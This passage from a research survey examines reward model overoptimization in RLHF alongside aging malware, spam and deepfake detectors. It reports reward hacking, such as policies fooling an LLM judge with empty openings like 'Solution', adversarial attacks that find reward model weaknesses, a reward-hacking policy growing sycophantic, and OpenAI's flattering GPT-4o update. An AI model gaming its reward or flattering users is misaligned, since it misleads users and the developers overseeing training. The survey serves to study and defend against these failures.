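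The gold model can also make mistakes. One prompt in Gao's experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The gold model gave 0.48 to "A sponge" and 0.55 to a muddled answer about potholes, which the small reward model also scored higher. If the two models share such errors, the gold reward understates overoptimization. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between reward models might prevent their results from carrying over to real training. The gold reward could also overstate overoptimization, since the gold model might score good answers too low when they are unlike anything in its training data.

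Raychev and colleagues' results show what a gold model can miss. Their gold judge agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of human-written story pairs, but that doesn't establish how well it judges stories written by a heavily optimized policy. In one run it rated highly, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. A reader who saw several of them would notice at once, but the judge compared only two stories at a time. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories from policies trained with reasoning and non-reasoning reward models, it preferred the story from the non-reasoning side 42 times, which is close to chance.

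*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares whole distributions of scores because comparing only the means can miss disagreements about the highest-scoring answers, which have the most influence on training.

### Tasks with correct answers

Researchers don't need a simulated judge when they can check answers directly. Gui and colleagues used mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming tasks where correctness was already known. They tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with up to 32 answers per prompt.

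In 59 of the 65 combinations, the reward model's top-scoring eighth of answers were at least as likely to be correct as the average answer. The six exceptions were all programming tasks. In one, the share of correct programs peaked at n = 2 and fell by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. In three others, choosing the highest-scoring program was worse from the start than choosing at random. One of those reward models had 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't guarantee protection.

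These results are reassuring only for light optimization, because n = 32 is about 2.5 nats. In a further test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, or about 4.5 nats, none of four reward models showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer. One declined when given only the answer, with correctness peaking at n = 4, but the changed prompt format may have caused this.

Gui and colleagues also prove that a curve that is still rising can fall later. An error that affects only the top thousandth of answers has little influence until n approaches 1,000, so a test with 32 answers would almost certainly miss it.

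## Retraining and hardening reward models

The reward models in the experiments above stayed fixed while the policy changed during training. Developers can instead pause training, collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers, fit a new reward model and continue. They can also search for answers that the reward model scores too highly and train it to score them lower before the policy learns to produce them. Both approaches have made reward models last longer, but neither has eliminated overoptimization.

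### Four rounds of iterated RLHF

Iterated RLHF repeats the cycle of labelling, reward modelling and policy training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied it in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 million and a gold model with 7 billion. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers then fitted a new reward model to these choices and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four.

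From the second round on, a developer has to make three choices:

| Choice | Options tested | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the new reward model | The newest 1,000; 1,000 drawn equally from all rounds; all of them | All of them |
| Score for the policy to maximize | The newest reward model's; the mean or minimum over all rounds' models; that of one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
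| Starting point for the policy | The original policy; the end of the previous round; a blend of the previous round's start and end | The original policy |

In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance under all three ways of choosing comparisons, provided the policy had restarted from the original. Keeping every comparison gave the highest gold reward, particularly between 50 and 200 nats.

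Much of that advantage probably came from the amount of data. By the fourth round, the reward model trained on all the data had four times as many comparisons as the others. The model trained on an equal sample from each round, no larger in total than the newest batch, did only slightly better than the one trained on the newest batch alone. Gao and colleagues found that reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so these experiments began at a size where extra data should matter most. A developer who already has hundreds of thousands of comparisons might gain less by keeping old ones.

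Fresh answers helped even when the amount of data was fixed. A reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons did much better in the fourth round than in the first. Results with human labels also suggest that old comparisons become less useful. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chat product, gives accuracies of only about 50% to 60% for reward models on batches collected after their training data.

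Combining reward models helped less than keeping all comparisons. Averaging their scores or their weights worked about as well as using the newest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, however, taking the mean or minimum score had come close to keeping all comparisons by the fourth round. Taking the mean or minimum requires every past reward model to score every answer during training.

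The results depended heavily on the policy's starting point. Policies that continued from the end of the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which leaves the learning algorithm few alternatives to reinforce. Starting from a blend of the policies from the start and end of the previous round gave steady improvement on average, but the seeds that had overoptimized most strongly did not recover. A malware detector that fails one month can work well the next if it gets the right labels, but in RLHF the damage from a bad reward model can persist in the policy after developers replace the reward model.

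Gains flattened after three rounds, and every configuration still showed some overoptimization after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared the distribution of the reward model's scores with that of the gold model's. Within each round, the two distributions became more alike as the policy approached the answers the reward model had trained on, then diverged as the policy moved beyond them.

More rounds might eventually produce a reward model that stays the same when retrained on answers from the policy it was used to train. A theorem guarantees convergence to such a model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a very different policy optimal.

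### Which answers to label

Labelling the latest policy's answers doesn't always expose its faults. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studied a bias that appeared more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and that RLHF amplified until nearly every answer had it. Further rounds followed, and in each one GPT-4.1 ranked four new answers to each of 2,560 prompts. The amplification weakened from round to round, but so did the improvement in the policy's win rate.

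This happened because almost all the new answers were biased, so most new comparisons were between two biased answers. Such comparisons give no evidence about whether the bias is good or bad, and only dilute the older comparisons in which the preferred answer was the biased one. To learn to give a trick a low score, a reward model needs comparisons between answers with and without it, and a policy that uses the trick in every answer no longer produces them.

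*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) identifies another gap in retraining. Ordinary iterated RLHF labels samples from the optimized policy, which reveal answers the reward model overrates but not those it underrates, because optimization has driven the policy away from them. For example, if a reward model underrates blunt but correct answers, the policy stops writing them, and nobody labels any in the next round. To cover both kinds of error, the paper proposes sampling answers from the optimized policy and keeping each with a probability that is higher for answers the policy rarely writes.

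### Reweighting old comparisons

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama tried to make better use of old ones in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method addresses the problem noted earlier, that the best fit to early answers is a biased estimate for a later policy. Suppose quality rises with length up to 200 words and then falls, but the reward model can represent only a straight line. The best line slopes upwards for a starting policy that writes 50 to 150 words, but downwards for a later policy that writes 250 to 350. Collecting more comparisons of short answers would not correct this, because it would only make the estimate of the upward slope more precise.

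Importance weighting corrects this by counting each old comparison according to how likely the current policy would be to produce it. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the weight is

w = [π(A) / π₀(A)] × [π(B) / π₀(B)],

where π is the current policy and π₀ the starting one. If the current policy is three times as likely to write A and half as likely to write B, the comparison counts 1.5 times. The formula leaves out the probability that a person prefers A, because it's the same whichever policy wrote the answers. The method therefore corrects for a changed mixture of answers but not for a change in what people want.

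Ackermann and colleagues paused policy training at intervals, refitted the reward model with new weights, then resumed training. As judged by a gold model, a 1-billion-parameter policy for summarizing Reddit posts beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary RLHF and 73.6% after three corrected stages. Three other policies gained between 9 and 28 points on the same task, but the two chatbot policies gained only about 3. Refitting added about a fifth to the running time. In a longer run with one seed, the win rate rose from 68.6% after two stages to 71.7% after three, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five.

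The weights may have contributed little to these gains. If each word piece in two 100-piece answers becomes 10% more probable, the comparison between them gets a weight of about 190 million, and a few such comparisons would dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 190 million into about 1.02. They also limited any increase to about 0.2%, although comparisons that had become very improbable could lose more weight than that.

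They also changed the KL penalty to keep the policy near the previous stage's policy rather than the original. In a one-seed test, ordinary RLHF had a win rate of 59.6%. Changing the penalty but keeping the old reward model raised it to 67.5%, not far below the full method, which reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Weaker flattening, which gives the weights more influence, brought no consistent improvement.

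Most of the gain thus seems to come from letting the policy move farther, which means the original reward model was still useful beyond the point where the ordinary penalty had held the policy. A toy problem with two-dimensional actions and no flattening provides stronger evidence for the weights. Ordinary training stalled on this problem, while the corrected version came close to the best possible policy in three stages.

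### Co-training without human labels

Other methods update the reward model alongside the policy and generate the labels automatically. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) assume that each policy update is an improvement. They pair answers from before and after the update, label the newer one as better, and retrain the reward model on these pairs and on comparisons labelled by the old reward model. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way reached a length-adjusted win rate of 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model.

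The before-and-after pairs accounted for most of that lead, since retraining only on the old reward model's labels lowered the win rate by 6.3 points. The updated reward model was also better for training a different policy, which suggests that it had learned more than patterns specific to the first policy.

These labels assume that newer answers are better, but that assumption fails when a developer most needs a new reward model. Once a policy has passed its peak, its newer answers are worse, and labelling them as better trains the reward model to give high scores to answers that exploit it. Shi and colleagues guard against this by keeping the policy checkpoint that most often beats the previous policy, but the old reward model judges the comparisons, so a policy that exploits it would pass. They warn that overoptimization may occur if the rounds continue without limit.

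In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues update the reward model at every training step. They add a small component that reads the policy's internal activations for each answer. For labels, they use the reward model's own highest- and lowest-scored answers in each group. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and to 78.6% with another.

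The activations seem to have supplied the useful information. When the experimenters updated only the scoring layer on the reward model's own labels, the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter chat policy rose from 30.2% to 31.8%, while the full method raised it to 38.2%. On summarization, self-labelling without the activations reduced the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%. Malware detectors also often got worse when retrained on their own predictions. One risk of reading the activations is that training may reinforce any pattern in them that raises the score, whether or not the answer improves.

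Co-training can also preserve a gain without increasing it. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained on mathematics problems against a fixed reward model peaked at 58% accuracy on a standard test, then fell below 52% around step 120 as its reward jumped to nearly the maximum. A policy trained against a reward model that kept updating avoided the collapse and finished at 58.05%. A developer with a reliable test could have got nearly the same result from the fixed reward model by stopping training at the peak.

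### A policy trained to find errors

Ordinary policy training is an inefficient way to find a reward model's errors. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy specifically to find them. Their method, Adv-RM, uses the target reward model's score r₁ and a second reward model's score r₂. The attacking policy receives

r₁ − λr₂ if r₁ is above the average score of ordinary answers, and r₁ minus a large penalty otherwise.

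With λ around 10, the attacker does best by writing answers that the target scores above average and the second model scores very low. Such disagreement suggests that the answer is bad and unlike the training data. Under a strict definition of success, the attack worked on 92.9% of prompts with both the threshold and the large λ, on 16.4% with equal weights for the two models, and on none without the threshold.

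Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with an ordinary policy that they overoptimized by training it for three times the optimal number of steps. They used 128 prompts and counted an attack as successful if the target reward model and a gold model ranked two answers in opposite orders. Adv-RM succeeded on 99.3% of prompts and the overoptimized policy on 8.3%. Many of the overoptimized policy's answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

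The attacker had some advantages, including four attempts per prompt and the second model's scores during training, but the main difference is its objective. An ordinary policy can often raise its score by writing a better answer, while the attacker is rewarded for answers that seem bad to the second model. Attacks such as REPLICANT, in which every successful evasion harms the defender, therefore probably overstate how fast a reward model would become unreliable when training an ordinary policy. They are still a fair guide to how many errors the reward model has, and longer or stronger optimization might reach more of them.

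Large public reward models had the same problem. Four people judged 50 pairs of answers per method without knowing which method had produced them:

| Target reward model | Success of overoptimized policy | Success of Adv-RM | A weakness it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% | Answers that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
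| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 18% | 79% | Missing punctuation |

These attacks rarely transferred between reward models. A few worked on the Skywork model, but none transferred between the two Nemotron models. Android malware altered to fool one detector fooled others much more often, so a second reward model may be a better safeguard in RLHF than a second detector is against malware. This would only hold if the two reward models make different errors, and three targets are too few to show that they do.

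### What hardening gained

To harden a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with an ordinary answer, labelled the ordinary answer as better without asking human annotators, and retrained the model from scratch. They added about 1,000 such pairs. Adding more made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded.

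Policies could then train for about three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared, or two to three times as many in the experiments with real preference data. Their best gold reward rose only slightly.

This improvement differs in kind from the one Gao and colleagues saw with larger reward models. Under their formula for reinforcement learning, a lower β both delays and raises the peak. With the invented coefficients used earlier, a β low enough to triple the steps to the peak would roughly double the peak gold reward, from 1.79 to 3.74. Hardening seems mainly to have slowed the decline, although nobody fitted the formula to these runs and their KL penalty complicates the comparison. It gives developers more time to notice a problem and stop, but it doesn't produce a much better policy.

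It also tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses any bad answer that both reward models overrate. Such shared errors may be common, since reward models often learn from similar data. The attacker failed after two rounds, but a larger training budget might make the attack work again, as it did against McFadden and colleagues' malware detectors.

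### Protection against other attacks

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether hardening against one kind of attack protects against others. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model in several ways and attacked each version. The first three attacks in the table edit a rejected answer until it outscores the preferred one. HotFlip chooses replacement words using the reward model's gradients, while plausible swaps come from a separate language model. The last attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a preferred answer and succeeds if the score rises at all. The figures are success rates in percent.

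| Hardened against | Simple edits | HotFlip | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Simple edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| HotFlip | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Several attacks combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

Only training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated that weakness. Plausible swaps, which none of the training covered, still succeeded 97% of the time against the model with combined training. The success rates are high partly because the attacker could take up to 512 steps and try 256 candidates at each. The combined training did raise the average number of steps a plausible swap needed from 49 to 83.

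Hardening the reward model modestly improved the policies trained with RLHF. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies against ordinary and hardened reward models and had another language model compare their answers. Policies from the moderately hardened version won about 46% of comparisons and lost 40% to 43%, depending on the KL penalty, and the rest were ties. They also stayed closer to the starting policy. A more strongly hardened reward model also trained better policies than the ordinary one, but it fitted held-out comparisons worse, so a developer choosing by held-out fit alone would have rejected it.

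One result suggests that protection can extend to other domains. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to exploit a frozen reward model and another, the auditor, to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activations. An auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. Reward hacking also generalized across domains, as a policy trained to game programming tasks became more sycophantic even though it was never rewarded for flattery. Different exploits may therefore produce similar activations inside a reward model even when the answers look very different.

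### Parallels with malware detectors

Results from the two fields agree most closely on hardening. Like McFadden and colleagues' detectors, hardened reward models resist the attacks used in training much better than they resist unfamiliar attacks.

Both fields also report diminishing returns, but Kan and colleagues varied the number of labels, while Wolf and colleagues added the same number each round. The reward-model experiment therefore doesn't show whether 4,000 labels work better in four batches of 1,000 or forty of 100.

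Malware research gives weaker support to the advice to keep old data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues kept an Android detector's F1 high for years using only the latest three months of apps. Old comparisons are probably more useful to a reward model than old apps are to a malware detector, because most malware doesn't start over, while the policy in the most reliable version of iterated RLHF returns to its starting point each round and passes through the same kinds of answers again.

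These reward-model experiments don't cover several of the more worrying detector results. Monthly retraining left detectors almost as easy to attack as before, but Wolf and colleagues didn't test their retrained reward models against an attacker like Adv-RM. Ordinary retraining also undid part of the detectors' hardening. A developer who hardens a reward model and then retrains it on new human comparisons could lose protection in the same way. Bukharin and colleagues kept the adversarial pairs in the training set when they retrained, which may prevent this, but they didn't test whether the hardening lasts through later rounds of human labelling.

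## Field reports: filters in service and reward models in real training runs

No accounts or customers were at stake in the experiments described so far. Filters in service face people who profit from beating them, and companies train reward models on whatever human judgements they have at the time. Field reports can show how soon problems appear and who notices them. They are weaker evidence about causes, because companies seldom run an unprotected copy of a product for comparison, and they choose which failures to publish.

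### Spam filters that stop learning

Grier, Ma and colleagues (2011), in *Design and Evaluation of a Real-Time URL Spam Filtering Service*, presented Monarch, which checks links as people post them to web services. It opens each link in a browser, records the page's text, the addresses the page contacts and any redirects, and then uses a linear classifier to predict whether the link leads to spam. Thomas (2013), in *The Role of the Underground Economy in Social Network Spam and Abuse*, tested Monarch on links from Twitter and from email providers' spam traps. On equal numbers of spam and harmless links, Monarch missed 17.6% of the spam and flagged 0.87% of the harmless links.

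Thomas then measured how Monarch's classifier performs when training stops. One version trained once, on four days of links, while another retrained every four days. Over 20 days, the first version's error rose gradually and the second's stayed roughly level. DREBIN, by contrast, held its score for nine months and then declined in steps. Twenty days is too short to show whether the error of Monarch's classifier would have kept rising smoothly.

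The features the classifier relied on disappeared at very different speeds. After 15 days, 77% of the features taken from the web addresses in email spam were gone, compared with 60% of those describing the spammers' domain records and 30% of those describing their servers' IP addresses. Spammers can register a new domain name cheaply, but moving to new servers costs more.

Spam on Twitter kept its features longer than email spam did. Thomas attributes this to Twitter spammers having little need to evade blacklists or filters. If that is right, a filter ages faster when people are trying to evade it, an effect that can't be seen in archived malware. But the difference may have other causes, because the two groups of spammers ran separate campaigns and shared only about a tenth of their features. A classifier trained on email spam missed 98.9% of Twitter spam, far more than classifiers missed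 after 20 days of aging.

Monarch was a research prototype running on live data. No service used its verdicts to block links, so the measured decline, like those in the malware replays, doesn't include any adaptation by adversaries to the filter itself. The computing needed to keep it current would have been cheap. Daily retraining took an hour on 50 rented machines and accounted for $527 of a monthly bill of about $1,600. Labels were harder to get, because the blacklists that identified spam on Twitter often listed a link only some time after it was posted.

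An earlier study, *Identifying Suspicious URLs* (2009), used a live feed of labelled links from a large webmail provider and also found that continual retraining on newly seen features was critical. Classifiers that updated as links arrived could beat those that retrained in batches, because a batch can hold only limited data.

### Attack and response at Facebook

Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, describe defences that were actually in service. By March 2011 they made 25 billion checks a day. Stein and colleagues divide each contest with an attacker into four phases:

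| Phase | What is happening | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attacker operates unnoticed | Attacker |
| Detect | The company has noticed and is preparing a response | Attacker |
| Defense | The response works | Defender |
| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around it | Defender |

The cycle then starts again. In one phishing attack, a few accounts sent messages with links to a fake login page, and each victim's account then sent more of them. Facebook's system detected the attack in its eighth hour and began returning accounts to their owners, and the volume of messages then fell. Stein and colleagues present this attack as an illustration, so eight hours may not be typical.

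They argue that when damage grows this quickly, a fast response can matter more than an accurate one. They would rather have a filter with a 2% false-positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. An average such as AUT doesn't capture this, because it counts a missed message in the first hour the same as one in the tenth.

Attackers also changed their methods in response to particular defences. Early phishing messages were easy to filter because their subject lines were predictable, so the attackers added punctuation, formatting tags and images. Facebook then turned to users' spam reports and senders' network addresses, which forced the attackers to route their messages through hijacked computers. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend choosing features partly by how hard they are for an attacker to change, even if other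 features would make the classifier more accurate at first. Thomas's figures on the lifetimes of domain names and server addresses support that advice.

Another of their tactics was to hide the response from the attacker, who could still see messages sent from a suspected phishing account. The intended victims could not see them, so the attacker took longer to notice the change. Developers can't do this with a reward model, because the policy learns from the scores they would need to hide. But they could keep a second scorer out of training and use it only for checking.

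### What an operator knew at the time

Most evaluations of malware detectors use labels that antivirus companies settled on months after a file appeared. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) reconstructed what an operator would have known each week. They used 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014, along with the antivirus verdicts from each submission. They retrained their detector every week and used it to classify the following week's files. For the final labels, they had programs rescanned in early 2015, at least eight months after the last submission.

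The table shows the share of malware caught when the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files.

| Order of files | Labels used for training | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Final | About 92% |
| By date | Final | 91% |
| By date | Those available at the time | 72% |
| By date | The same, plus 10 expert reviews a day | 77% |
| By date | The same, plus 80 expert reviews a day | 89% |

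Ordering the files by date lowered the result by only about one point, whereas using the labels available at the time lowered it by 19. Date order mattered far more for DREBIN in the replays by Kan and colleagues, but they never retrained DREBIN, while this detector was never more than a week old. For a detector that is retrained often, stale labels may be a bigger problem than stale files. The 19-point drop also suggests how optimistic the earlier retraining experiments could be, since many of them supplied the final labels immediately.

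Among programs that VirusTotal scanned more than once, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first and last scan, and only 0.25% lost at least five. New malware is therefore often labeled harmless when it enters the training set, and the detector learns to accept it.

Even a short delay in getting labels reduced detection. With 1% of harmless files flagged, the detector caught 92% of malware if it had the final labels immediately, at most 84% if they arrived after a week, at most 80% after four weeks, and 76% with only the antivirus verdicts available at the time. Botacin and Gomes likewise found that late labels could cancel much of the benefit of retraining. Retraining more often helped less, and shortening the interval below about two weeks added little.

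The expert reviews recovered most of the loss, partly because Miller and colleagues reserved them for the most suspicious files that antivirus products hadn't already flagged. They skipped flagged files because those verdicts were rarely wrong. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this way of choosing files and two other changes to the labelling process together caught 17 percentage points more malware than reviewing the files whose classification was least certain.

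These experts were simulated, however, and a "review" revealed the final label. When Miller and colleagues made the reviewers miss 10% of malware and wrongly flag 5% of harmless files, detection with 80 reviews a day fell from 89% to 82%. Real analysts might also make more of their mistakes on the best-disguised malware, a pattern that the simulated random errors don't reproduce.

### Deepfakes in circulation

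Deepfake detectors try to tell AI-generated or AI-altered images, video and audio from genuine recordings. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested existing detectors on material that users of social media and of a free checking service had flagged as suspicious during 2024. Its main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5. The first two columns of figures are averages over three freely available detectors for each medium.

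| Medium | Older benchmarks | Material from 2024 | Best free detector after further training | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The free detectors went from nearly perfect to little better than guessing. Chandra and colleagues report that scores fell on average by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the individual video scores they list imply a fall of about 41%.

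Age explains only part of this. People tended to submit material they couldn't judge themselves, so the collection is harder than a random sample of what circulates. It also covers 52 languages and includes recordings with background music, which made detectors less accurate even after further training. Videos that appeared to be made by diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, are better evidence of aging. Two of the free detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on these videos than on others. The gap narrowed to 5.4% after the detectors were trained on part of the 2024 material, which included other diffusion videos.

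That further training used 60% of the collection and left the rest for testing. Both parts came from 2024, so the improved scores measure how well detectors can catch up with that year's fakes, but not how well they would detect fakes from 2025. The commercial audio score should also be treated with caution, because the labelling team consulted commercial detectors when it couldn't trace a recording's source.

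Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, follow a detector made by their company, BitMind, through several updates. The detector draws on a competition in which some participants earn rewards for producing fakes and others for detecting them, and new fakes enter the competition's test set about every four hours. The company periodically freezes a version for customers. A November version had an AUC of 0.842 for images and 0.864 for video on fakes from generators it had never trained on. Later versions reached 0.902 and 0.936.

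These gains show that updating helps, but they don't isolate the effect of fresh data, since a newer version can also differ in design. The results also come from the company's tests of its own product, though it published the test software and some unflattering results. On the 2024 video collection, the detector had an AUC of 0.822, above the best commercial score in the table. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine videos, it caught only 24% of the fakes. An operator who can tolerate few false alarms would find it much less useful than its AUC suggests.

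### How often companies refresh reward models

Anthropic was updating its reward models about once a week by 2022, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Paid workers talked to the latest models and chose between two answers at each turn. Anthropic then retrained the reward model and the policy on the enlarged dataset and gave the workers the new policy. The workers clearly preferred the resulting models to those trained on a fixed dataset. Bai and colleagues also ran comparisons with equal amounts of data to check that the benefit didn't come just from having more.

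Their reward models were less well calibrated for high-scoring answers, so a given lead in score predicted people's preferences less reliably. The early data contained few answers that good. As the policy improved, it therefore produced more answers in the range where the reward model was least reliable. The weekly updates helped by adding comparisons of better answers.

Bai and colleagues also tested how long a reward model lasts without an update. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then optimized a policy against one model and used the other only to score it. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave the policy higher scores than the other did. Larger reward models were more robust.

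This is one of the few limits a company has stated from its own training work, but it is probably too generous. Both reward models learned from the same pool of workers, so their scores would still agree on any bias the workers shared. The weekly schedule shows how often Anthropic found it worthwhile to collect new data, and a reward model might have stayed useful for more or less than a week.

Meta followed a similar routine for Llama 2 in 2023, collecting human comparisons in weekly batches and training a series of reward models for five successive versions of the chat model (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*). The team collected new comparisons from the latest version before each round because they expected a reward model's accuracy to fall quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on. The low accuracy on later batches in *CharacterFlywheel* suggests that the problem has persisted.

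### A judge that accepted empty answers

Some developers replace the reward model with a general-purpose language model that compares each answer with a known correct one and replies yes or no. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which this method failed completely, even though access to the correct answer should make the judge harder to exploit. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, or word pieces, and consisted only of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct.

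Zhao and colleagues noticed the collapse themselves. It was easy to see because answer length fell sharply while the KL divergence surged, and anyone who read a few outputs would have known something was wrong. The collapse in *Cooper* was similarly abrupt. In both cases, training would have looked successful to a developer who watched only the reward.

They then tested a range of judges on ten such empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, across five sets of questions. The table shows how often each judge accepted them and how well it agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

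| Judge | Empty responses accepted | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 0.80 |
| The same, trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 0.91 |
| The same, with 20,000 truncated answers added | 0.1% | 0.90 |

Checking the judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers gave little warning of the failure. The judge from the failed run agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted empty responses more than four times as often. The ordinary answers were a model's real attempts at the problems, so hardly any of them would have resembled what the policy eventually produced.

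To fix the judge, Zhao and colleagues had a language model write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. The resulting judge almost never accepted the ten test responses, even though they weren't in its training data. Without the fragments, training on the 160,000 graded answers had already cut the acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, even though the grades came from the same Qwen2.5-72B model that had failed as a judge. The fragments helped most in the worst case, where they reduced acceptance from 11.5% to 2.9%.

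Other remedies were less dependable. Letting the judge reason first and take a majority vote lowered the large Qwen model's acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the small model's rate from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question, so that the judge saw only the answer and the reference solution, cut the large model's rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions.

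Ten fixed phrases are a much weaker test than a policy that keeps searching for exploits. The hardened judge blocks one kind of exploit, and the experiments on malware and reward models described earlier give reason to expect that others exist.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI's failure in April 2025 was harder to spot. On April 25 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained within days. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28, a process that took about a day.

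In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked helpful. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It didn't publish a run without the ratings, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

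Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and people who tried the new model in a limited test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy specifically. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add such tests, treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions.

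The three days between release and rollback measure how long it took the public to expose the fault and OpenAI to act. The policy had already learned to flatter during training, and OpenAI did not report the step at which this began.

Stein and colleagues counted user feedback among Facebook's main advantages over attackers, though they also had to limit the influence of unreliable reporters. People who mark a message as spam are usually right, but a thumbs-up on a flattering answer records an immediate reaction, and the user may later judge the advice differently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The limited release was a poor check on how the added reward had changed the model, because both relied on much the same kind of reaction.

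## What theory says about how long a fixed scorer can last

The experiments show that scorers degrade but not always why, so it's hard to tell whether more data, a stronger penalty or fresher labels would help most. Theorists have studied simplified versions of the problem that they can solve mathematically. The assumptions behind all of these results fail for real reward models and malware authors, and how they fail matters as much as the formulas.

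### Selection on noise

As noted earlier, if a reward model's errors are independent noise, and both the noise and the true value are normally distributed, the true value rises more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues show that

expected true gain = score gain × Var(truth) / (Var(truth) + Var(noise)),

where Var is the variance and each gain is the distance above the starting average.

If true quality has a variance of 1 and the scorer's noise has a variance of 0.5, two-thirds of any score gain is real. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then beats the average score by about 3.1 points, of which 2.0 are real. For the best of 10,000 answers, the score gain is 4.7 points and the true gain is 3.1. The first 3.6 nats of KL divergence therefore produce 2.0 points of real improvement, while the next 4.6 nats produce only 1.1.

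The gains shrink because very high scores are rare, but they never turn negative, since two-thirds of each additional point is real improvement. A scorer with only this kind of error would overstate the policy's progress but would never stop being useful for improving it.

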